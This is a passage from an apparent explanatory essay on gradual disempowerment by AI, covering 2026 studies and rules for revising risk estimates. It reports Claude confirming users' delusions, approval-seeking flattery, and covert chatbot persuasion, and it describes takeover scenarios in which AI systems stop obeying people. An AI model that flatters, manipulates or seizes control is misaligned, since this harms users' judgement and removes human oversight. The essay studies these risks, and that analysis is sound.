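A gradual loss of control could still happen within a few years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who expected extinction in 10 to 20 years but thought people might irrecoverably lose control in one to five, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on them. On that view, people could lose control gradually before any machine attacked them. The process might also begin before AI can work alone, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants.

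The objection disputes the timing of gradual disempowerment but not its mechanism. Someone who expects AI to become capable of a takeover within months of matching human workers should give gradual disempowerment a low probability as the final outcome, even if they accept every step of the 2025 argument. To judge the timing, it would help to compare how quickly organisations give AI authority over money, staff and weapons with how quickly AI gains the abilities needed for a takeover.

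### Would people fight back?

Jedlička's paper of August 2026 criticizes a different part of the argument. He accepts that AI could disempower people, but thinks the 2025 paper and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms leave out most of the resistance this would provoke. He thinks that resistance makes the smooth decline they describe unlikely.

Jedlička himself proposes a "social singularity". A singularity usually means a time when AI advances beyond human understanding or control. A social singularity happens when people's reactions to that prospect become powerful enough to redirect AI, possibly before such AI exists. People could then make a prediction of disempowerment false by reacting to it. Jedlička imagines one bloc of people whose jobs and companions depend on AI, and another of people who have lost work or freedom because of it. He also expects regions to diverge, since the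 European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies.

Most of Jedlička's historical examples show that people are likely to resist, which is easier to establish than that they will succeed. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but the machines spread anyway. He also cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. They won limits on how studios could use it, but they had leverage because the studios needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will remove this kind of leverage. Jedlička notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution, but he does not show why those forces would fail.

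The idea of a social singularity is a better answer because it puts the conflict earlier. If people act on their fears while employers, armies and tax offices still need them, they can strike, refuse orders and vote with some effect. The argument therefore depends on people becoming alarmed well before these institutions stop needing them.

Regional differences lower the risk only if regions can keep their own policies. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each have a 70% chance of letting people lose their influence. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that it happens in all of them is about 34%. If a region that protects people falls behind and has to copy the others, that chance rises towards 70%. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect different policies, but says much less about whether a cautious region could keep its policies under competition.

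He grants that authorities might suppress a revolt and so strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently, that some paths would still end in disempowerment, and that his framework is not a complete predictive model. His criticism therefore counts more heavily against a smooth decline than against a permanent loss of influence, which could still follow twenty years of riots and reversals. Opponents of AI would have to win measures that reduce its use to make that loss less likely, and those measures would have to survive competition from places without them.

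## 2025 and 2026: early measurements and wider use of the idea

The outcome Kulveit and colleagues described would come mostly after AI can do nearly all human work, so nobody can observe it yet. If they are right, some early steps should already be visible: people leaving their judgements to AI, employers replacing workers with it, and AI changing what people believe. Researchers studied all three in 2026, but only one of the studies was about disempowerment.

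### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The most direct measurement comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which appeared in January 2026. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the work with three colleagues, two of whom, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the 2025 paper. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from about a week in December 2025.

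They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't her own view. Or she might be short of time, ask it to write her public comment, and submit one that misstates her view. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

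Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, where the patient depends on the doctor for medicines and for an understanding of the illness, which creates the potential for harm even if the doctor is honest. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion. For moderate and severe cases, the larger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened.

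| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

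These rates are low, at most about one conversation in 1,300, but at the highest rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

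Users usually asked for the kind of response they got. Some suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them and asked Claude whether they were imagining it, and Claude emphatically confirmed their suspicions. Claude rarely invented the false belief, and most users who had adopted one went on believing it. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Some regretted sending the messages, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me".

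The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. A developer who trained an assistant to maximise approval might therefore get one that flatters people into giving up their own judgement, which makes approval a proxy of the kind Christiano described in 2019. In practice the incentive may be weaker. The team tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, and found that choosing answers by its scores did not much change the rate of disempowering ones.

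In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As AI makes fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about them, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those rated. The team did not settle on a cause.

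The study covers one company's customers and looks at each conversation separately, so it could not detect a minister questioning an adviser a little less each month. The team could detect harm only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they consider the rates in the last column probable minimums. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but this check is weaker than it sounds because there are only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level in all but the severe cases.

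### From one user to a whole society

The team suggests how harm to individuals could spread. If people who work with AI assistants have given up their own judgement, their work will reflect values that are not theirs. If they are also more efficient, they will displace people who work without AI. For example, a newspaper whose columnists let an assistant choose their opinions might publish five times as much as its rivals and drive them out of business. Readers would then get most of their commentary from a paper whose views nobody on the staff really holds.

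The data do not show this happening. Disempowerment potential was most common in private life, where people are not competing to produce anything, and least common in technical work. The 2025 argument is about handing work over to AI, and programmers do a lot of that, yet by this measure they are among the least affected users. The study also did not test whether teams with disempowered members do better than others.

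A larger problem is that the definition leaves out power. The team notes that even a prisoner can count as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values within it. So could the people of the automated mining town after the council had stopped listening to them. The team accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so neither a rate of zero nor a rate of 5% would have settled the 2025 argument. The finding about ratings is more relevant to that argument than any other. It suggests that many people will not resist handing over their judgement, because they like doing so at the time.

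### Fewer jobs in call centres

Employers might replace call-centre workers early, because the job consists of conversations and companies already measure it closely. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before them, going back to 2009. At the average rate of decline, about 2% a year, the workforce would take some 32 years to halve. But the declines have steepened, and companies plan further cuts. The operator TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting.

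The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots. The timing does not prove that chatbots caused it, but a comparison within middle-income countries makes AI a more likely cause. Before ChatGPT appeared, call-centre jobs there grew along with other office jobs. Afterwards, call-centre jobs stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing.

The Philippines is an apparent exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. That industry includes much more than call centres. AI may also be moving some jobs, for example from Ohio to Manila, rather than eliminating them. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labour between countries more easily once AI removes language barriers.

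Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would be weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, because earlier machines also shrank particular occupations. If the 2025 argument is right, displaced workers will eventually have few other jobs to go to. Revelio Labs found that they still had some, mostly worse ones. Among those who changed jobs in middle-income countries, half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reached the growing, better-paid roles in technical support, customer success, or software and data. A former call-centre worker on lower pay has a little less influence as a consumer but can still vote, pay taxes and go on strike. A fall in office employment as a whole, followed by a fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, would be much stronger evidence for the argument.

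For some countries, the loss may matter more than the number of jobs suggests. According to research by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, cited by Revelio Labs, the jobs most exposed to automation in lower-income countries are a small share of employment, but many are entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into steady work. If those jobs disappear, people who already had little economic influence will be the first to lose it.

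### Strong persuasion that fades

Kulveit and colleagues feared that AI would come to shape culture better and faster than people can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested a small part of this by comparing AI with human persuaders in text chats about British policy. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, its effect on donations to Save the Children was more than three times that of professional canvassers.

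The AI won mainly by writing more. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and people could barely tell which claims were false.

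People can refuse to argue for a campaign, much as soldiers can refuse to obey orders, and AI persuaders could weaken that check. A campaign that would otherwise need a thousand canvassers could use AI instead of finding a thousand people willing to argue for it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that were already trying AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that wealthy organisations could replace their professional persuaders with AI, and that AI companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In both cases, however, some people would gain influence at the expense of others, and humanity as a whole would not lose it.

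The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

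AI persuasion also depends on people being willing to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument, the researchers concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli similarly argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in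 real campaigns.

These results are good evidence against the fear that today's chatbots can quietly turn a population against its own opinions. They are weaker evidence about how AI might affect culture over decades. Velez and colleagues studied adults who already held a view on the policy, while the 2025 argument concerns a society in which AI makes most of the culture. A child who grows up in such a society may have no earlier opinion for AI to change. To test that, researchers would have to follow people for years and compare heavy users of AI companions and AI-made media with similar people who use little of either.

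### Votes against data centres

In November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in a series of local ballots. AI companies need these buildings, so the votes show that ordinary citizens could still use the state to stop a powerful industry, which the 2025 paper would call explicit control. The votes also fit Jedlička's prediction that people would resist while they still had the means.

It is hard to conclude more from the vote, because both sides of the debate would have expected it to succeed. American governments in 2026 still depended on people's taxes, labour and obedience, so a successful vote is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though it is evidence against the view that citizens have already lost control.

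A data centre is also unusually easy to oppose, because it needs a particular piece of land and the people who live nearby can refuse it. The company can then look for another town with looser rules. Voters get no comparable ballot when a ministry lets AI draft more of its rules or when a bank stops reviewing its AI's decisions. It would be more informative to see whether the towns keep their bans if their neighbours grow rich from data centres, and whether governments that get more of their revenue from AI companies become less willing to respect such votes.

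### Who has taken up the term

In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published Eisenpress's *Gradual AI Disempowerment* with the subtitle "Could an AI takeover happen gradually?" A year later, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues made the phrase well known and attached it to a specific mechanism. 80,000 Hours then published both a profile of the subject and Wiblin's interview with Duvenaud. The profile gives reasons for doubt as well as the case for concern, so it helped spread the idea without fully endorsing it.

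CBS News brought the term to a wider public on 19 October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose full headline adds that the scenario "may be the hardest to stop". Its reporter, Shaun Raviv, held a fellowship from a nonprofit that funds journalism about AI. In the article, researchers advise starting to prepare now, and one calls the danger "a civilization-scale problem".

A day later, Landymore (2026) retold the story for the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, and used the term more broadly. His examples include workers whose colleagues mock them as "meat proxies" for letting AI do all their thinking, and hikers stranded on a dangerous mountain after following an AI's plan. These people relied on AI too much, but they lost no influence over the economy or the state. Such overreliance could be widespread in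 a country whose citizens remained firmly in charge. Someone who learned the term from these examples could believe in "gradual disempowerment" without knowing the 2025 argument.

The writer Gus Skorburg also accepts much of the argument, without relying on the term. In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), he argues that AI agents are currently far more capable than they are reliable, and that this protects people from a sudden takeover. He compares them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which started in Phoenix suburbs, where the roads were new and laid out on a grid and the sunshine was predictable, and became reliable there before moving to harder places. Skorburg expects that most attempts to make AI agents reliable will involve rebuilding human work around them, and he worries more about this than about a rebellion. For example, a hospital might reorganise its records and procedures so that an AI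 can follow them, and find ten years later that its staff can't run the wards without it.

People can use the term or accept the argument without changing their probability estimates. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment was at "the very top of my list", which ranks the risk but doesn't give its probability. Someone could rank it first at 60%, or at 3% if they gave every other scenario 1%. A scenario can also rise to the top of someone's list because they have become less worried about the others. A reader convinced by Skorburg's argument would at least have reason to lower their estimate for a sudden takeover in the near future and raise it for slower harms, though their total could still go up, go down or stay the same.

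## How credences should change when a new possibility is recognised

Someone who already has an estimate of AI risk and then hears of gradual disempowerment cannot always revise it by the standard rule for changing credences. That rule, conditioning, applies when a person learns that something they had already considered is true. After they learn A, their new credence in any claim B should be

P(A and B) / P(A)

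Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a sudden takeover, 5% to other AI catastrophes and 75% to no AI catastrophe, and then learns that no takeover will happen. Conditioning on this removes the 20% and scales the rest up to 100%, which gives 6.25% to other catastrophes and 93.75% to none. "No catastrophe" remains 15 times as likely as "other".

Conditioning on evidence can rule out possibilities but cannot add new ones. If a person's credences in the possibilities on their list sum to 100%, they are certain that one of those possibilities is true, and no evidence they condition on can make them less certain. A possibility missing from the list has no credence for conditioning to scale up. To add it, the person needs awareness growth, which means coming to consider something they had not considered before.

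### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for awareness growth, and published the final version in 2013. "Bayesian" is the usual name for the approach that treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by conditioning. Conditioning takes credence from possibilities that the evidence rules out and shares it among the survivors in proportion to what they had. Karni and Vierø run this backwards. The new possibility takes its credence from the old ones, again in proportion to what they had. If P is the person's credence before and Q is their credence afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

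Q(A) / Q(B) = P(A) / P(B)

In an expansion, the new possibility lay outside everything the person had considered. Columbus, in one of Karni and Vierø's examples, could plan for reaching India, turning back or ending up at the bottom of the ocean, but not for finding a new continent. If the new possibility gets credence n, every old credence shrinks by the same factor:

Q(A) = (1 − n) × P(A)

In a refinement, a possibility the person had already considered splits into finer ones. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone who wonders whether tonight's film will be in French or German, and then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. "French" splits into "easy French" and "difficult French", and the parts together keep what the whole had:

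Q(A₁) + Q(A₂) = P(A)

The person's credences in French and in German stay the same.

Karni and Vierø derive these results from assumptions about how people choose. For expansions, the main assumption is that learning of a new outcome should not change anyone's preference between two bets that pay the same if that outcome happens. A sailor who prefers a bet on reaching India to a bet on turning back should still prefer it after hearing that there may be a new continent, as long as both bets pay the same if the ship finds one. If all such preferences stay fixed, the relative likelihoods of the old outcomes also stay fixed.

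### Three answers from one estimate

The forecaster with the 25% total now reads about gradual disempowerment. How the estimate should change depends on where that scenario was before.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Other AI catastrophes | No AI catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | not listed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Expansion, with 10% for the new scenario | 18% | 10% | 4.5% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
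| 4 points out of "other" | 20% | 4% | 1% | 75% | 25% |
| 10 points out of "no catastrophe" | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 35% |

If the forecaster had never pictured anything of the kind, this is an expansion, and every old credence shrinks by a tenth. The total rises by 7.5 points even though the credence in sudden takeover falls by 2.

If "other" already covered the new scenario, recognising it refines that category and the total stays at 25%. In the last row, the new scenario's probability comes entirely from futures the forecaster had counted as safe, such as those where AI obeys its owners, so there is no reason to change the credence in sudden takeover.

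None of these rows shows a reallocation, in which the probability of takeover falls and the total stays the same. Under reverse Bayesianism, recognising a third possibility cannot by itself make takeover less likely relative to "no catastrophe". A refinement could look like a reallocation if the old 20% covered more than its label suggested. For example, a forecaster who had counted every future with machines in control as "takeover" might now split the 20% into 14% sudden and 6% gradual. Otherwise, reallocating requires some reason to think a sudden takeover is less likely than before.

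The rule also leaves open how much credence the new scenario should get. If a forecaster gives it credence n, a total risk of R rises to R + n(1 − R). Starting from 25%, a forecaster who gives the new scenario 2% ends at 26.5%, and one who gives it 30% ends at 47.5%, though both have followed the rule. The increase is smaller when the starting risk is higher, so the same 10% that takes one forecaster from 25% to 32.5% takes another from 90% to 91%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap and reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't tell people what credences to start with either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but forecasters still have to choose n, the most important number, by judging the argument for the new scenario themselves.

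### A credence for the unknown

People in the original model act as if their list of possibilities were complete, however often they have been wrong before. The sequel, *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014, published in 2017), adds an outcome called "none of the above". In its example, a patient chooses between an old drug and a new one that did better in trials. The patient might bet that the new drug is more likely to work but still take the old one, for fear of side effects that nobody has discovered. Together, the bet and the choice of drug show that the patient gives some credence to an outcome they cannot describe.

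When somebody discovers a new outcome, the ratios among their credences in the fully described possibilities stay the same. The ratios among their credences in the partly described ones also stay the same, once each has split into what is now known and what remains unknown. But the balance between the two groups can shift, depending on how the discovery affects the person's sense of how much they don't know. For example, each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore, while the discovery of atoms suggested there was more to find out than anyone had thought.

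Suppose the forecaster's 5% for "other" covers every possibility not listed, and they give gradual disempowerment 4%. The table shows one possible result for each reaction.

| What remains unknown seems | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Other AI catastrophes | No AI catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smaller than before | 20% | 4% | 1% | 75% | 25% |
| as large as before | 19.2% | 4% | 5% | 71.8% | 28.2% |
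| larger than before | 18.5% | 4% | 8% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

In the last row, gradual disempowerment accounts for less than half of the combined credence in the new scenario and the new "other". The rest comes from discovering that the old list was incomplete. Reacting this way is reasonable for someone who had assumed that specialists had already described every serious danger.

A forecaster might also expect more such discoveries. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson argued that there are hardly any general rules for responding to awareness growth after it happens, but surprisingly strict rules for how people can expect themselves to respond to growth they foresee. For example, it would be odd to report a total of 25% while feeling sure that scenarios named next year will raise it to 35%. A forecaster who expects that rise has reason to assign more probability to "other"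 now.

### Which old credence stays fixed?

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, objects to reverse Bayesianism with two cases that have the same structure but seem to need different answers.

In one example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be either of them, so you give each a credence of 50%. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 50% to "a tenant is singing". Then you realise there might be another tenant. It seems natural to make room for this possibility by lowering your credences in Bob and the landlord by the same small amount. "A tenant is singing" then becomes more likely than "the landlord is singing".

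In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 50% to heads, 50% to tails and 50% to a lion. Then you find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay at 50%, and only the lion should become less likely. If you kept heads and the lion equally likely, as you did with the landlord and Bob, your credence in heads would drop below 50% because of a picture on the tails side.

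In each case, two descriptions that used to have the same credence now have different ones. You cannot keep all the old ratios unless you give the new possibility no credence, so you have to choose which to keep. Your credences before the discovery don't settle the choice, because they were the same in both cases. Mahtani also tests a restricted version of the rule from Steele and Stefánsson's work, which gives the right answer for the shower and the wrong one for the coin.

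Risk estimates can have this problem too. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to obey its owners in exactly those futures that contain no AI catastrophe, and so gave 75% to each. Gradual disempowerment under obedient AI separates the two. What should stay fixed depends on where the 75% came from:

- If it came from evidence about obedience, such as years of work on training methods, the case resembles the coin. Obedience stays at 75%, the 10 points come out of "no catastrophe", and the total rises to 35%.
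- If it came from weighing the few scenarios the forecaster had heard of against one another, the case resembles the shower. "Takeover" and "no catastrophe" keep their ratio, the total rises to 32.5%, and obedient AI becomes slightly more likely, at 77.5%.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by separating awareness growth into two stages, first revising awareness and then extending belief. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. In practice, a forecaster should work out what "no catastrophe" used to mean before changing any probabilities.

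### When the new idea bears on the old ones

A sailor who hears of a continent in the way should become less confident of reaching India relative to turning back, because the continent makes India harder to reach. Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule because, in some cases, a new possibility affects how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

In their everyday example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that the two of them are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This possibility, which you had never thought of, makes an affair less likely relative to their being good friends. Similarly, physicists had already considered whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion when Einstein proposed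 special relativity, and the new theory changed how likely they thought each answer was.

Refinements can have the same effect. When the filmgoer realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult, they expect it to be easy because they think the cinema's owner is simple-minded. They associate easy language with thrillers, so they become more confident that the film is a thriller than that it is a comedy.

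A defender could say that these people first become aware of more possibilities, which leaves the ratios fixed, and then learn something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing in the second step would count as learning. They conclude that the rule holds for two old possibilities only when the new awareness is irrelevant to how they compare. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since generalised the original rule so that a discovery can eliminate some of the old possibilities.

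The objection matters a good deal here because people who hear about gradual disempowerment usually also hear claims that bear on sudden takeover. For example, an argument that AI will spread slowly, with no single system far ahead, makes gradual disempowerment more plausible but is also evidence against a sudden takeover, which is easier if some systems get far ahead before anyone can respond.

Suppose the forecaster first expands their list, and then accepts that AI will spread slowly. They judge that slow spread is half as likely in futures that end in a sudden takeover as in the others. They halve the 18% for takeover, then scale all the probabilities up so that they total 100%.

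| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Other AI catastrophes | No AI catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | not listed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| After the expansion | 18% | 10% | 4.5% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| After also accepting slow spread | 9.9% | 11.0% | 4.9% | 74.2% | 25.8% |

The total ends up almost where it began, and the forecaster's credence in takeover has halved. The new scenario accounts for about 9 points of the final total, because the total would have fallen to 16.7% if the forecaster had accepted slow spread without ever hearing of gradual disempowerment. Comparing only the first and last rows hides this addition and makes the change look like a reallocation.

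Other claims have the opposite effect. For example, a forecaster who is convinced that gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely should raise the probability of takeover relative to that of "no catastrophe". The total probability of catastrophe would then rise by more than it would from adding the new possibility alone.

### Starting again from scratch

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, doubts that people must preserve the old ratios between their credences. In his example, you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and assign a credence of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably assign a quarter to each of the four positions, since you would have done so had you known of them from the start. Your credence in "liberal"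 is now twice your credence in "conservative", although the two were equal before.

Pettigrew extended six philosophical arguments for conditioning to awareness growth. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they support three different rules for new awareness, ranging from no constraint at all to one he finds implausibly strict. He argues that even the strict rule applies only while people still trust their old credences. New evidence seldom destroys that trust, because people have usually considered the possibility of getting it. New possibilities destroy it more often, because nobody can consider a specific possibility before becoming aware of it.

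A new possibility can also expose a flaw in the old credences. If you think Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and consider no other options, you would pay £1 for a bet on each position that returns £3 if it wins. You break even if one of the bets wins and lose £3 if Jan turns out to be a leftist, so you had no chance of making a profit. A forecaster who had divided 100% between "machines seize power", "people misuse AI" and "people flourish" would be open to the same kind of loss.

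Pettigrew's view seems to fit many p(doom) figures better than a ratio rule does. Someone who reached 20% for takeover by imagining four or five possible futures has little reason to preserve the ratio between that figure and any other. They would do better to ask what they would have said if gradual disempowerment had been on the list from the start. Someone whose 20% came from a detailed analysis of how AI training can fail has more reason to keep it. A drawback of starting again is that a person who has publicly defended a total of 25% can choose new components that still add up to 25%.

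### Did the new scenario always have a place?

Pettigrew and the defenders of reverse Bayesianism all allow that a new possibility can lie outside everything a person had considered. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this is a mistake. Her example is someone holding a wrapped book who thinks it is either a novel or a collection of poems. Their awareness might grow in several ways:

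- They realise that it could be a paperback or a hardback, which divides both options.
- They realise that poems can be in verse or in prose, which divides one option.
- They realise that it could be a collection of short stories, which is neither.

De Canson treats the short stories as a refinement too, although they look like an expansion. She does this by including in the person's beliefs, from the start, a catch-all for anything other than a novel or poems. On her view, awareness growth is an increase in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart. Critics object that nobody has a principled way to put a number on a catch-all whose contents they can't describe. De Canson argues that this is no reason to reject catch-alls. Researchers in the 2020 survey did put a number on one, giving "other scenarios" a median of 20%.

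If de Canson is right, the expansion row in the first table describes something that cannot happen. The forecaster's three categories cover every possible future, and gradual disempowerment, when it is an existential catastrophe, belongs under "other AI catastrophes" by definition. Dividing that category leaves the total at 25%. A forecaster who now thinks 5% was far too low for that category needs a reason beyond having learned the name "gradual disempowerment", such as the argument that it is likely.

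This is the tidiest of the answers, but it assumes people meant what their categories strictly implied. Many people who say "no catastrophe" are probably picturing a few good futures and have never asked whether those futures meet the definition.

### Was 2025 awareness growth?

To solve her puzzles, Mahtani proposes that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. She compares two guests at Bob's flat, neither of whom has considered that another tenant might live there. One is visiting for the first time and the place looks like communal housing, so news of another tenant only mildly surprises them. The other is a close friend who has often stayed in the small, cosy flat, and is astonished by the news. The difference makes sense if each guest already had some attitude towards the possibility. People likewise have attitudes towards things they know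 but can't recall at the moment.

By this standard, the naming of gradual disempowerment in January 2025 was hardly awareness growth for specialists. Anyone who had read Christiano's 2019 post or the production web story had already considered a slow loss of control, and Critch had estimated the probability of one version of it. The new name gave these people no reason to change their total risk estimates, though it may have helped them divide an old category more finely.

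Christiano had said that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web. A specialist who agreed could describe disempowerment by obedient AI, but gave it almost no credence. For that specialist, the argument that came with the name could be what Karni and Vierø treat as a separate kind of discovery, in which someone learns that an action can lead to a result they had thought it could not cause. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and the disease, but did not think one could lead to the other.

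When someone discovers such a link, Karni and Vierø's formula works as it does for an expansion, and credence in all the other outcomes falls proportionally to make room for the newly possible one. A specialist who had ruled out disempowerment by obedient AI, but was convinced by the 2025 paper, could therefore end up with a higher total even though every part of the scenario was familiar. If they had already given it even 1%, ordinary evidence could have raised that credence without a special rule.

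Some specialists may have changed their minds without any new evidence. Mahtani describes a philosopher who is thinking about three propositions, sees how they are related, and changes her credence in one of them. She was already aware of all three and has learned nothing new about the world. Someone who already knew that states depend on taxpayers and that AI might replace workers could have changed their mind in the same way, by seeing how the two are related when they read the 2025 paper. Mahtani regards such cases as a challenge for Bayesian theories in general.

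For people who knew AI risk only as a story about rebellious machines, awareness growth is a much better description. In October 2026, CBS News presented gradual disempowerment as a doom scenario its readers had never heard of. If these readers had counted every future with obedient AI as safe, their total risk estimates could rise by the full credence they now give the new scenario. But some may resemble the guest in the communal housing. A person who has watched a town decline after its main employer left might not be very surprised by the scenario, even if it is new to them.

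An experiment could separate the effect of awareness from the effect of the argument. Researchers would ask people to estimate the total risk, show half of them a short, neutral description of gradual disempowerment and the other half the same description plus the full argument, and then ask again. If the description alone raised people's estimates, they had probably left the scenario out before. If estimates rose only among those who also read the argument, persuasion would be the better explanation. Comparing people who had and had not read the 2019 post would show whether specialists had already included the scenario.

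## How to count gradual and sudden failure without counting either twice

A forecaster who gives gradual disempowerment some probability has to decide which futures that probability covers, because some futures contain both a slow handover and a seizure of power. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that people permanently hand over their institutions, a 25% chance that AI systems seize power, and a 10% chance that both happen. The chance of at least one is 30% + 25% − 10% = 45%. Simply adding 30% and 25% gives 55%, which counts the shared futures twice.

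### How each failure can lead to the other

A slow handover can make a takeover easier, as one co-author of the 2025 paper argued. An AI that only answers a shipping company's emails can't close a port, but once its owners put it in charge of scheduling the ships, paying the crews and running the cranes, it can close the port by stopping work.

A takeover that starts suddenly can also finish slowly. AI systems might seize control in a week and then ignore people for decades, during which life would look much like the later stages of Critch's production web.

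### Three rules for sorting a mixed history

Imagine the following history:

- **2030 to 2036:** Companies and ministries hand most of their work to AI. In 2036 a new government tries to put officers back in charge of military supplies and finds that nobody knows how to run them. From then on, no government has a realistic chance of regaining control.
- **2041:** The AI systems that run the army, the banks and the power grid stop taking orders. Within a week, people control nothing important.
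- **2041 to 2065:** Automated industry takes over the farmland, and the last people die in 2065.

A forecaster could call this gradual or sudden, depending on the sorting rule.

| Sorting rule | What decides the category | Category for this history |
|---|---|---|
| First irreversible step | The event after which nobody could have prevented the catastrophe | Gradual, because of the handover by 2036 |
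| Proximate cause | The event that directly brought the catastrophe about | Sudden if the catastrophe is the loss of control, gradual if it is extinction |
| Speed | How long people took to lose their influence | Gradual if the clock starts in 2030, sudden if it starts in 2041 |

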